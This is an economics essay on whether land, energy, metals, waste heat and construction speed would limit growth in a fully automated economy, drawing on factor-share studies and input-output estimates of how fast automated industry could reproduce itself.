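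The measured share also omits resources that earn no rent. Sunlight falling on a desert earns almost nothing because there is so much of it. Wild fish in the open ocean may earn nothing, even if they are scarce, because nobody owns them, and in that case the measured share is too low.

### How land's share fell

Land's share of income was once much larger. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2023), a draft on English productivity since 1250, estimates that land's share fell from 38% before 1760 to 15% by 1860. Labor's share rose from 45% to 67% over the same century, while capital's hardly changed.

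The 38% comes mainly from how much wages rose when plagues killed workers and fell when the population recovered. It equals land's income share only if production was Cobb-Douglas. If land and labor were gross complements, the true share was lower, and the economic historian Gregory Clark puts it at about 20%. For the period after 1760, Bouscasse and colleagues could use data on rents and capital. Rents rose only modestly while the numbers of workers and machines grew very fast, which implies that production had come to depend much less on land. Bouscasse and colleagues credit the steam engine, which ran on coal and replaced animals that needed land for feed. In the version published in 2025, productivity grows somewhat more slowly, but land's declining importance still explains much of the faster growth in output.

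*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) explains the decline with a model in which the same good can be made in two ways. The farm method uses capital, labor and land, with exponents of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The factory method uses only capital and labor, with exponents of 0.4 and 0.6. At first the factory method is too unproductive to be worth using, so land earns 30% of income and population growth absorbs every improvement in technology. But factory technology improves by about 1.2% a year and farm technology by only 0.1%, so factories eventually become profitable, and workers and capital start to move into them. Three generations later, farms employ less than 1% of the economy's labor and less than 1% of its capital. Each farm still pays 30% of its income for land, but land's share of total income has fallen below 0.3%.

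US data show a similar decline. According to Hansen and Prescott, farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870, 37% in 1929 and 9% in 1990. These are asset values rather than income shares, but if farmland returned 5% a year, its rent fell from 4.4% of GDP in 1870 to less than 0.5% in 1990. The 4.4% is well below England's 15% in 1860. The United States had much more land per person, but the gap also shows how much these estimates depend on the method.

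Land's share fell even though land was becoming scarcer relative to workers and machines. A growth forecast that extrapolated the English share of 1750 would have been far too pessimistic. However, Hansen and Prescott's model gets its result by assuming that factories need no land. That is a reasonable approximation when factories cover a tiny part of a country, but not when output has grown a thousandfold and factories, mines and power plants compete for the same ground.

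### When a small share means a small effect

A factor share measures how much a small change in an input changes output. If energy earns 4% of income, 1% less energy lowers output by about 0.04%. Similarly, under Hulten's theorem (1978), a 1% improvement in an industry's productivity in an efficient economy raises output by 1% of that industry's sales.

Baqaee and Farhi show how this rule fails for large changes. Losing most of the electricity supply would do far more damage than losing most of Walmart, even though each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP and the theorem therefore treats them as equally important. The theorem is exact for changes of any size only under Cobb-Douglas, where shares are constant.

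Their main example is the oil crisis of the 1970s. They estimate that world oil production fell by 13% relative to its trend between 1973 and 1980. Using oil's 1972 share of 1.8%, the estimated loss of world output is 0.23%. But oil's share rose as oil became scarcer, and using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares gives a loss of 0.61%. The initial share therefore gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of 2.6, although the loss is small either way.

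Larger changes can produce much larger errors. The table gives the loss of output in an economy where energy initially earns 4% of income.

| Cut in energy supply | Loss under Cobb-Douglas | Loss at an elasticity of 0.5 | Loss at an elasticity of 0.25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 8.8% | 26% | 71% |

The last row also applies to growth. An economy that expands everything except energy tenfold has a tenth as much energy per machine, as if it had lost 90% of its supply. Its output would fall short of a tenfold rise by the percentages in that row.

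Shares can also drift over decades without any sudden shortage. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US productivity would have grown by 87% between 1948 and 2014 if each industry had kept its 1948 share of sales. It grew by only 68%, because industries with slow productivity growth came to make up a growing share of the economy. Extrapolating the 1948 shares would therefore have overstated productivity growth by more than a quarter. Complementarity may not explain the whole shift, since part of it may have come from consumers wanting different things as they got richer.

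### What the flat share since 1970 implies

Eden and Kuruc ask whether a larger population makes people richer or poorer in the long run. More people have more ideas but must share the same resources. A larger population makes people richer if net research returns, which Eden and Kuruc put at about 0.3, exceed the resource share of 0.03. The same comparison determines whether growth accelerates in a fully automated economy. In both cases, the resource share would have to rise about tenfold to reverse the result.

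They consider such a rise unlikely for populations near today's size. Labor and capital have grown much faster since 1970 than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish, yet the resource share has not risen. If technology improved all inputs equally, this implies an elasticity of substitution of about one.

The flat resource share over half a century is good evidence against strong complementarity between natural resources and other inputs, but not against mild complementarity. If labor and capital together had doubled relative to natural resources, starting from a resource share of 3%, the share would have risen to 20% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and to about 6% at 0.5. At 0.8 it would have risen only to 3.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of the usual swings in fuel prices.

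Even the evidence against strong complementarity disappears if technology was saving resources. In this example, the share would have stayed flat at any elasticity if resource-augmenting technology had improved about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than other technology. This is plausible, since Hassler and colleagues estimated energy-saving progress of 2.44% a year after 1973. Eden and Kuruc acknowledge this explanation and show that it doesn't change their result about population. It matters more for an automated economy, which might grow too fast for resource-saving technology to keep up.

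The income share of natural resources has fallen over time in the United States, China and India. Eden and Kuruc write that this suggests resources have been complements, but their equation implies the opposite. If resources become relatively scarcer and their share falls, the elasticity of substitution must be above one, unless technology explains the decline.

They have "little confidence" in statements about much larger populations, and would recalibrate the model if the share began to rise. Full automation would take the economy well outside their data, because none of the inputs they plot has grown more than fivefold since 1970. At an elasticity of 0.5, the resource share reaches 30% once labor and capital have grown 14-fold relative to resources, which would take about 90 years at 3% growth a year and ten years at 30%. At an elasticity of 0.8, labor and capital would have to grow about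 37,000-fold relative to resources to reach the same share. The work Trammell and Korinek cite therefore supports a low share at the start of an expansion, but provides little evidence about later stages.

### How scarce labor keeps resources cheap

Today's resource share is low partly because labor is scarce. The number of workers limits how many machines an economy can usefully run, and therefore how much it will pay for land, ore and fuel. Suppose resources earn 3% of income, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 between resources and a Cobb-Douglas combination of capital (exponent 0.4) and labor (exponent 0.6). Ten times as many machines with the same number of workers would raise the resource share to 7%. If investment could also build ten times as many workers, the share would rise to 24%.

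The post *Explosive growth from substitution* compares AI, which might free production from its dependence on labor, to the steam engine, which freed it from its dependence on land. In England, most of the income share that land lost went to labor, which had become the scarcer input. If labor loses its share in turn, some of that share could go to natural resources, although under Cobb-Douglas all of it would go to the owners of machines.

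Automation could also raise the share directly if machine workers need more resources than people do. A person's food counts as consumption, while a robot's electricity and metals are costs of production. If machines take over work that now earns 60% of income, and a tenth of their cost ends up as resource rent, the fixed-factor share rises from 3% to 9%. If only a hundredth does, it rises to 3.6%. We can't infer from today's shares which figure is closer, because people still do most of the work. But cheap machine labor would lower extraction costs, which could make poorer deposits worth using and hold rents down.

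### Signs that fixed factors had begun to bind

The clearest sign that fixed factors had begun to bind would be rents growing faster than output for many years. Rising rents alone would not show this, because rents grow as fast as output even when the fixed share is constant. Higher spending on energy would not show it either, since the money could be paying for more power plants rather than for rent. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, which summarizes Baqaee and Farhi's work, likewise treats changes in sales shares as the evidence that an input matters more than its initial share implied.

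A single price spike would be weak evidence because it may not last. By 1986, spending on crude oil had fallen back to its 1972 share of world GDP. A simultaneous rise in the income shares of farmland, minerals and energy sites would be stronger evidence, especially if it continued after producers had time to open new mines and build new plants.

England before 1800 is an example of an economy constrained by land. In Hansen and Prescott's data, land rents rose and fell with the population. Between 1410 and 1510, when the population was about a third below its trend, real wages were more than 50% above normal. If land constrained an automated economy in the same way, rents would rise with the number of machines and the return on each machine would fall, even as technology improved.

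Land prices might give an earlier warning than rents, because buyers pay for the rents they expect. But very fast growth would probably raise interest rates, which would lower the price of all future income. The price of land relative to other long-lived assets would therefore be more informative than its price relative to GDP.

The signs would appear earlier if the elasticity were lower. Without resource-saving progress, the first doubling of output would raise the share from 3% to 6% at an elasticity of 0.5, but only to 3.6% at 0.8. Strong complementarity would be easy to detect early, but in an economy growing by 30% a year it would leave only a few years to respond.

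## How much energy, land and material is physically available on Earth?

A resource's income share reflects how scarce it is now rather than how much of it is left, so physical quantities are a separate check on how far an automated economy could expand. Erdil and Besiroglu put the sunlight hitting the Earth at $4.4 \times 10^{16}$ watts and human energy use at about $4 \times 10^{13}$ watts, so energy use could grow about a thousandfold. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold expansion that they round up to a hundredfold. If resource use must rise in step with output, land is the tighter of the two limits.

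### Checking the figures

Both of Erdil and Besiroglu's energy figures are inaccurate, and both errors make the room for growth look smaller than it is. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts). The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 655 exajoules, or 21 terawatts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 40 terawatts is about twice as high.

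Their figure for sunlight is about a quarter of the usual one. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts and absorbs about 121,500. The economist Wim Naudé uses these values in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026). The error probably came from multiplying the average sunlight over the Earth's whole surface by the area of the disk it presents to the sun, which is a quarter of the surface area. With both figures corrected, energy use could grow about 9,000-fold before it matched the incoming sunlight. Trammell and Korinek's ratio of more than 5,000 is lower because it counts only the sunlight that reaches the ground.

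Nobody could capture all of that. If panels turned a fifth of the sunlight on land into electricity, covering every continent would yield about 5,500 terawatts. But electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy in fuel. According to the Energy Institute's review, two thirds of today's energy supply ends up as waste heat, so only about 6 terawatts do useful work. Panels on all land would supply about 900 times that amount, so the original estimate of a thousandfold is reasonable, though for different reasons.

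Solar energy also takes up land. Expanding useful energy a hundredfold with solar power would require about 17 million square kilometers of panels, 11 times the present built-up area, and the gaps between rows would take up more land. Much of this could go in deserts, which are not counted in the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land.

The land estimate counts farms and forests as free space, although they cover more than four fifths of habitable land. If people kept all the farms and forests, built-up land outside the deserts could expand only about tenfold. But machines don't need fertile soil or mild weather, and factories can have many floors. A hundredfold is a reasonable rough estimate of the room for expansion, but it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

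### How long the room would last

If resource use grows at a rate $g$ a year and can expand by a factor $H$, it reaches the limit after

$$t = \frac{\ln H}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. The table gives the results for several amounts of headroom.

| Room for expansion | 2% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 67-fold (built-up land) | 212 years | 44 | 16 | 6.1 |
| 100-fold | 233 | 48 | 18 | 6.6 |
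| 1,000-fold | 349 | 72 | 26 | 10 |
| 9,000-fold (all incoming sunlight) | 460 | 96 | 35 | 13 |

Large errors in the headroom make little difference to how long fast growth can last. Correcting Erdil and Besiroglu's energy figures raises the headroom about eightfold, which adds 107 years of growth at 2% a year but only eight at 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth could become explosive even if output could rise no more than a hundredfold, as long as the shift to full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year, which is below their 30% threshold for explosive growth, so their conclusion holds only if growth speeds up along the way. If growth rose steadily from 3% to 54% over the 20 years, for example, it would pass 30% in the twelfth year, when output had grown only about fivefold and was still far below the limit. If the same expansion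 took 80 years, growth would average 6% a year and might never become explosive.

### Fuels and metals

Fossil fuels and uranium would run out quickly in such an economy. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium at about 640,000 exajoules, nine tenths of it coal. That would last roughly a thousand years at the present rate of use, but only 21 years if use grew by 30% a year.

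These are estimates of resources, which include deposits that nobody can profitably extract today. Reserves are only the known deposits that people can extract profitably. Goff points out in *Limits to Growth* that the Club of Rome's 1972 report of the same name projected from known reserves how long oil and gas would last, and that even in its scenario with five times those reserves, both would have run out by now. Reserves grow as prices rise and technology improves. But even a large error would matter little under fast growth, since ten times as much fuel would last only nine years longer if use grew 30% a year.

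Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that deuterium, the fusion fuel in seawater, holds more than twenty million times as much energy as the other fuels combined, enough for 25 billion years at the present rate of use. If use grew 30% a year, it would last 86 years, assuming people could use it that fast on Earth without overheating the planet.

Using metals does not destroy them, as it does fuels, so an economy can recycle what it has already mined. Metals are also plentiful if ore quality doesn't matter. The top kilometer of the continents contains about 30 parts per million of copper, enough for roughly half a million years of mining at today's rate. Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that the rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the crust and should not limit growth permanently as long as there is energy to extract them. The physical limit on metals is therefore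 mostly a limit on energy, though poorer ores also cost more to mine.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Coal, uranium and deuterium release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, so the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat. Solar panels mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Waste heat limits energy use separately from carbon dioxide, since a fusion-powered economy would emit none and still warm the planet.

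By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, the power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the Earth absorbs sunlight $S$ and people add heat $P$, its temperature rises from $T$ to

$$T\left(1+\frac{P}{S}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The table uses an average temperature of 15°C (288 kelvin) and 121,500 terawatts of absorbed sunlight. Its figures are for a case where all the energy used comes from sources other than the sun.

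| Energy use, as a multiple of the present | Waste heat (terawatts) | Warming by the formula | Years to reach it at 30% growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 190 | 0.1°C | 9 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 1.1°C | 18 |
| 1,000 | 19,000 | 11°C | 26 |
| 11,600 | 220,000 | 85°C (oceans boil) | 36 |

The real warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. At a hundredfold expansion, waste heat comes to 3.7 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, about the same extra heating as from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Climate scientists' central estimate is that such a doubling would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C. A fusion-powered economy would therefore have a serious climate problem after a hundredfold expansion, even with nearly all its fuel left. Reflecting 1.6% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs would cancel the heat, but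 people would have to manage the climate indefinitely.

Naudé applies this arithmetic to a growth explosion. He assumes that a superintelligent AI raises output growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows nine tenths as fast. Starting from 18 terawatts, waste heat would boil the oceans in about 30 years. He also gives a figure of 26 years, which requires energy use to grow as fast as output. If energy use grew at its historical rate of 2.3% a year, boiling the oceans would take about 414 years.

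The boiling point is a strange milestone because, as Naudé notes, the planet would become too hot for people long before then. A more useful date is when energy use reaches a hundred times its present level, which on his assumptions happens in about 15 years.

His claim that growth powered entirely by renewable energy would also boil the oceans is wrong. Panels on the ground can't release more heat than the sunlight that arrives. Even if they covered the whole planet and absorbed all the sunlight it now reflects, they would add at most 52,500 terawatts of heat, or about 27°C of warming by the formula. That would be catastrophic, but growth in solar power would run out of sunlight before it boiled the oceans.

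Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grows by about 1% a year, whether the energy comes from the star or from the planet. Their conclusion that the source makes no difference is easier to accept at this scale, because a thousand years of 1% growth multiplies energy use 21,000-fold, to more than twice the sunlight the Earth intercepts. Solar power could reach that level only by bringing in sunlight that would have missed the planet, which adds heat just as fusion does.

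Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the oceans would boil in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. They take that rate from data centers, but AI uses only 1.5% of the world's electricity, or about 0.3% of its energy. If only AI's energy use grew that fast, the oceans would boil about 40 years later. In their simulation, which ignores climate, the oceans' deuterium runs out in 2200. By then, energy use would be more than 100,000 times the level at which the oceans boil under their formula, so most of that fuel is useless for growth on Earth.

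### How many machine workers could the Earth support?

The number of machine workers the Earth can support depends on how much power each one needs. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for a leading data-center chip in 2023 imply about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second in practice, slightly more than their estimate for a human brain. Such a chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts. A robot body also needs power, as do the factories and mines used to build and maintain it, so a plausible total is between 1 and 10 kilowatts per worker.

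Solar panels on a tenth of the world's land would generate about 550 terawatts, which could run 550 billion machine workers at 1 kilowatt each, or 55 billion at 10 kilowatts. Even the lower number is about 16 times the present human workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers. If that number grew by 30% a year, it would reach 55 billion in 24 years and 550 billion in 33.

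### Can output grow without using more energy?

Resource use has historically risen with output, but more slowly. According to the Energy Institute, world energy demand grew sixfold over the past 75 years while the world economy grew 14-fold. Energy use per unit of output therefore fell by 57%, or about 1.1% a year. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) gives a preliminary figure of 1.8% for the fall in 2025, up from 1%.

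Total energy use has still kept rising. It grew by 1.3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), which attributes the slower growth partly to efficiency and partly to a weaker economy and less need for cooling, so one year of slower growth is weak evidence of a new trend.

How much this trend would help a fast-growing economy depends on what drives the trend. Over the 75 years, energy use grew about 0.68% for every 1% of output growth. If that ratio persists, a hundredfold increase in energy would support an almost 900-fold increase in output. But if efficiency improves by 1.1% a year however fast the economy grows, and output grows at 30% a year, the same increase in energy would support only about a 120-fold increase in output. Automated research could speed up efficiency gains, so the second case is probably too pessimistic. Still, some of the past improvement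 came from replacing old equipment and from people spending more on services, and there is little reason to expect either to keep pace with 30% growth automatically.

The choice matters less for Naudé's date. With a ratio of 0.68 instead of 0.9, his oceans boil after 40 years instead of 30.

Some of the available gains are large but can happen only once. If two thirds of energy supply is now wasted, eliminating all of that waste would triple the useful energy, but growth of 30% a year would use up that gain in about four years.

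Computing has much more room for gains in energy efficiency. Naudé cites Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the 2023 chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum. Efficiency can therefore double 17 times, which is enough for 34 years if computing doubles every two years. After that, energy use has to rise with the number of operations. Better chips would reduce the energy needed to lift a load or smelt steel by far less.

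Output has no fixed ratio to energy or land. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) makes this point in *How long can we sustain economic growth?*, rejecting the claim that infinite growth is impossible on a finite planet on the grounds that growth often means using fewer resources than before. But in models of full automation, much of the early growth comes from building more machines, and each machine needs power and land. Growth could later come from better products that need no more energy, but it would then depend on the pace of technical progress rather than on how fast machines can multiply.

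### Resources in space

The sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures. Capturing all of it would require a swarm of collectors around the sun, and would let energy use keep growing for about another 1,090 years at 2% a year, or 82 years at 30%.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light becomes the limit. Suppose a civilization occupies a sphere of radius $X$ and needs energy use to grow at a continuous rate $r$. The volume it occupies must grow at the same rate, so its edge has to move outward at $rX/3$. This reaches the speed of light $c$ when

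$$X = \frac{3c}{r}.$$

At 15% growth, that is only 20 light-years away. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth at this rate would use up the sun's output in 204 years, and that other stars would add only 33 more.

Moving machines into space would also relieve the heat problem on Earth, provided they use their energy in space. Beaming the power back to the ground would add heat, as fusion would. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, describe plans for data centers in orbit, which would send back information rather than power. They mention free cooling as an attraction, but it would require large radiators. At 27°C, a one-gigawatt data center would need a panel of about 1.1 square kilometers radiating from both sides, even under ideal conditions.

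Earth has enough room for more than a decade of 30% annual growth, so these resources matter much more for how long fast growth could last than for whether it could start. To sustain that rate after land or heat became binding on Earth, space industry would already have to be large. If it made up 1% of the world economy when growth on Earth stopped, it would have to expand 31-fold in a single year to keep total output growing at 30%.

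## How much do mining, power supply and construction slow growth before physical limits bind?

Earth has room for a much larger economy, but that economy would need more mines, power plants and factories, which are slow and expensive to build. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how fast a fully automated economy could build them with today's production methods. He finds that output could double about once a year if the economy reinvested all of it. More expensive mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays would slow this growth considerably but not stop it.

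### The input-output method

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. Binder combines the 2017 US tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors, with data on the equipment and buildings each sector needs and how fast they wear out. He uses these to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand in constant proportions if it reinvests all its output.

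A simple model economy has two sectors, one making machines and the other electricity, and machines do all the work in both. Making 100 machines a year takes 100 machines in the factories and 100 units of electricity, and generating that electricity takes another 50 machines. So 150 machines produce 100 new ones a year. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, 15 of the new machines are replacements and 85 are additions, so the stock grows at a rate of 85/150, or 0.57 a year. Because new machines immediately help make more machines, this compounds to 76% over a year.

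In symbols, if each machine made per year requires $f$ machines in factories and $p$ in power plants, and a fraction $d$ wears out each year, the growth rate is

$$g = \frac{1}{f+p} - d.$$

If power plants needed twice as many machines, $p$ would rise from 0.5 to 1 and growth would fall to 0.40. Growth also depends on how the economy divides its machines between factories and power plants. If $p$ stayed at 0.5 but each sector started with 75 machines, the factories could make only 75 machines in the first year, growth would start at 0.40, and half the power plants would stand idle.

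With 398 sectors, the same balance has to hold for every product:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx.$$

Here $x$ lists each sector's output, $Ax$ is what industries use up in production, $Dx$ is what replaces worn-out capital, and $gBx$ is the new capital that lets every sector grow at rate $g$. Only one set of proportions among the sectors' outputs allows the fastest growth.

The economy in this model can produce all of its inputs. The model leaves out land, so growth never slows as the economy gets larger. We can therefore use the model to estimate how much slow and costly supply reduces growth, but not when a fixed supply would end growth.

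### How fast could today's industry reproduce itself?

Binder adds two sectors that replace human labor, robots and computing. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time workers. A server and its share of a data center cost $425,000 and replace about 130 workers. The table gives the resulting growth rates, which depend on how intensively factories use their equipment.

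| Utilization case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current operations | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Emergency: around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.26 | 0.55 |

These are continuous rates, like the 0.57 above. The emergency rate of 0.79 compounds to 120% growth over a year, and the 30% threshold for explosive growth corresponds to 0.26. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than people but equipment would still need to cool down.

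Having to replace workers slows growth surprisingly little in this calculation. If labor were free, growth in the emergency case would be 0.85 instead of 0.79. The result does not seem specific to the United States. With free labor and current operations, coarser data for 16 rich countries give average growth of 0.54, the same as the US figure in those data.

In an economy growing this fast, construction would have to rise from 5% of output to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026) models the transition using 71 sectors, without letting consumption fall below its present level. Factories that make machinery could double their output within months, because they start so small. Utilities take longest, because energy is already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. In the emergency case, with a half-year construction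 delay and half of output invested, energy production takes 4.3 years to double (an average of 17% a year) and another 2.3 years to double again (35% a year).

The first doubling would be only a little faster than some past industrial booms. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* puts the growth of South Korea's stock of physical capital at about 13% a year. For China, usually considered the fastest large industrial expansion on record, a common benchmark is 15% a year, which means doubling every five years. The second doubling would be at more than twice that rate. Automated growth could exceed China's record, because China's factories needed human workers and much of its investment went into housing and roads, which don't make more machines. But the case for growth of 35% or more rests on the model rather than on experience.

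The transition could also begin more slowly than the model implies, because the model assumes that capable robots are available from the start. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses an earlier phase in which AI directs human workers.

### Poorer ores

Mining differs from farming a fixed area of land because poorer deposits still yield metal, though they need more machinery per tonne. Binder models this by multiplying the capital that mines and wells need. The table shows growth in the emergency case.

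| Capital needed per unit extracted | All mining, oil and gas | Oil and gas only | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As now | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 times | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 5 times | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 20 times | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

In a shorter article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder puts mining at only about 1% of output and concludes that even large cost increases would slow growth only a little. The table supports this for metals but not for oil and gas. When all extraction needs ten times as much capital, the doubling time rises from 11 months to over two years. The effect is so large partly because industries in the model cannot use less of a material when it becomes expensive, as if the elasticity of substitution were zero.

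Each row also assumes constant costs. In reality, costs would keep rising as the economy used up its best deposits, so growth would move down the table unless technology or substitution prevented it.

Copper is probably the most important constraint among the metals that industry uses in bulk. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder assumes that the cost of mining is inversely proportional to the grade, because ore half as rich means digging and crushing twice as much rock. Miners have produced about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, nearly all of which is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital would take about 800 million more. The grade would then fall to 0.37%, and each tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining capital as today, or twice as much in an economy five times as large.

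A tenfold expansion would be much harder. At the present amount of copper per machine, it would require another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper, but estimates of total resources, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5-6 billion. Ordinary rock contains far more, but mostly as single atoms inside other minerals. Below a grade of about 0.1%, extracting copper requires breaking those minerals down chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

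Aluminum could replace much of the copper. An aluminum wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminum, and motors wound with it are about 1.3 times larger than those wound with copper. Aluminum is also one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, although smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Replacing a year's mined copper with half its weight in aluminum would take about 170 terawatt-hours, or 0.6% of the world's annual electricity. Copper scarcity would therefore raise costs, but probably only modestly.

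Binder estimates that declining ores for all metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. A commenter on the series objected that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Palacios, Abadias Llamas and colleagues, in *Producing metals from common rock*, also note that the energy needed rises toward infinity as the ore grade approaches zero. Binder's calculations don't cover gold from common rock. They stop at a twentyfold increase in capital for iron, gold, silver and other ores, which lowers emergency-case growth to 0.64. But the commenter acknowledged that people would use less as prices rose, and jewelry and gold bars could supply electronics makers for a long time. So although the objection rules out common rock as a substitute for ore, it doesn't show that electronics production would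 stop.

### Oil and electricity

Oil is a more serious problem than metal because people burn most of it. Binder estimates that people have used about 1,570 billion barrels and that 1,500 billion remain. He attributes about a third of past use, or 500 billion barrels, to building today's capital stock. A fourfold expansion would add three more such stocks, which would take all the remaining oil. Including the fuel people would burn for other purposes in the meantime, he estimates that each additional capital stock would take 700-1,000 billion barrels. In that case, the oil would run out when the economy had reached only two and a half to three times its current size.

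The estimate of 500 billion barrels may be too high because, as another commenter pointed out, some of the capital built with that oil is no longer in use. Investment is about a quarter of world output and, by Binder's estimate, uses 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average activity. At today's oil use of about 36 billion barrels a year, building capital worth three years of output would take closer to 200 billion barrels. Even this lower figure would allow only about one more doubling.

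Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large, and coal a far larger one. Factories can turn either into liquid fuel. The climate would probably limit growth before the coal supply did, so Binder also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Electric motors need about a third as much energy as engines, but solar and nuclear plants need more capital per unit of energy. The table again shows growth in the emergency case.

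| Energy supply | Growth at 2023 costs | Growth at projected 2030 costs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 |

For comparison, growth is 0.79 with fossil fuels at present costs and 0.58 if oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital. Full electrification would therefore slow growth much more than declining metal ores would. The figures for 2030 assume some technical progress, so they are slightly optimistic for an economy limited to today's methods.

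Another commenter objected that four hours of batteries is far too little to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Those batteries already lower growth from 0.68 to 0.45. If additional batteries slowed growth in proportion, 12 hours of storage would lower it to roughly 0.27, barely above the threshold for explosive growth. Some factories could shut down at night instead, but their equipment would then produce less. Nuclear power avoids the problem, but large reactors take years to build.

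### Construction time and consumption

Construction delays hardly matter at today's growth rates, but they matter a great deal when the economy doubles every year. Suppose an economy would grow at a rate $r$ if new capital started work immediately, but in fact it starts $\tau$ years after the economy commits the materials. The capital added today then depends on what the economy could produce $\tau$ years ago, when it was smaller. Growth is therefore

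$$g = r\,e^{-g\tau}.$$

A two-year delay lowers growth of 3% to 2.8%. The same delay lowers growth of 0.79 to 0.37.

The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders use some of the materials near the end. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Binder assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If mining also needs twice as much capital as it does now, growth in the emergency case falls from 0.70 to 0.59.

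People would also consume some of the output. In the standard economic model of saving, growth is

$$g = \frac{g_{\max} - \rho}{\eta},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the growth rate with full reinvestment, $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. Binder's figures fit a discount rate of about 10% and an $\eta$ of about 1.5. Growth in the emergency case then falls to 0.32, or 38% a year. The next table adds each cost to the ones above it.

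| Costs included so far | Growth, current operations | Growth, emergency case |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (free labor) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Twice the mining capital | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Under current operations, the final rate comes to 26% a year, slightly too slow to count as explosive.

The last three rows are probably too optimistic for an economy that stops using fossil fuels. Binder assumes that doubling mining capital covers both poorer ores and the cost of a renewable grid, but his separate model of solar power with batteries gives 0.45 rather than 0.70. With the same delays and saving behavior, the 0.45 would fall to about 0.20, or 22% a year. If people reinvested everything, it would be about 0.40, or 49% a year.

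So under today's methods, the saving rate could decide whether growth becomes explosive. Binder thinks competition would keep saving high, because within two years a country that reinvested everything could produce twice as much as an initially equal rival that reinvested half. This is plausible for governments in an arms race, but less convincing for owners who mainly want to live well.

### Could chips hold everything up?

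Some readers thought semiconductor production would be the main bottleneck, because chip plants are complex and take years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs (data centers make up only 0.5% of output in his model) and that the industry could offset long delays by building more capacity in advance. But he acknowledged that his sectors might be too broad to reveal a bottleneck in one specialized product and that he had not studied the question in detail.

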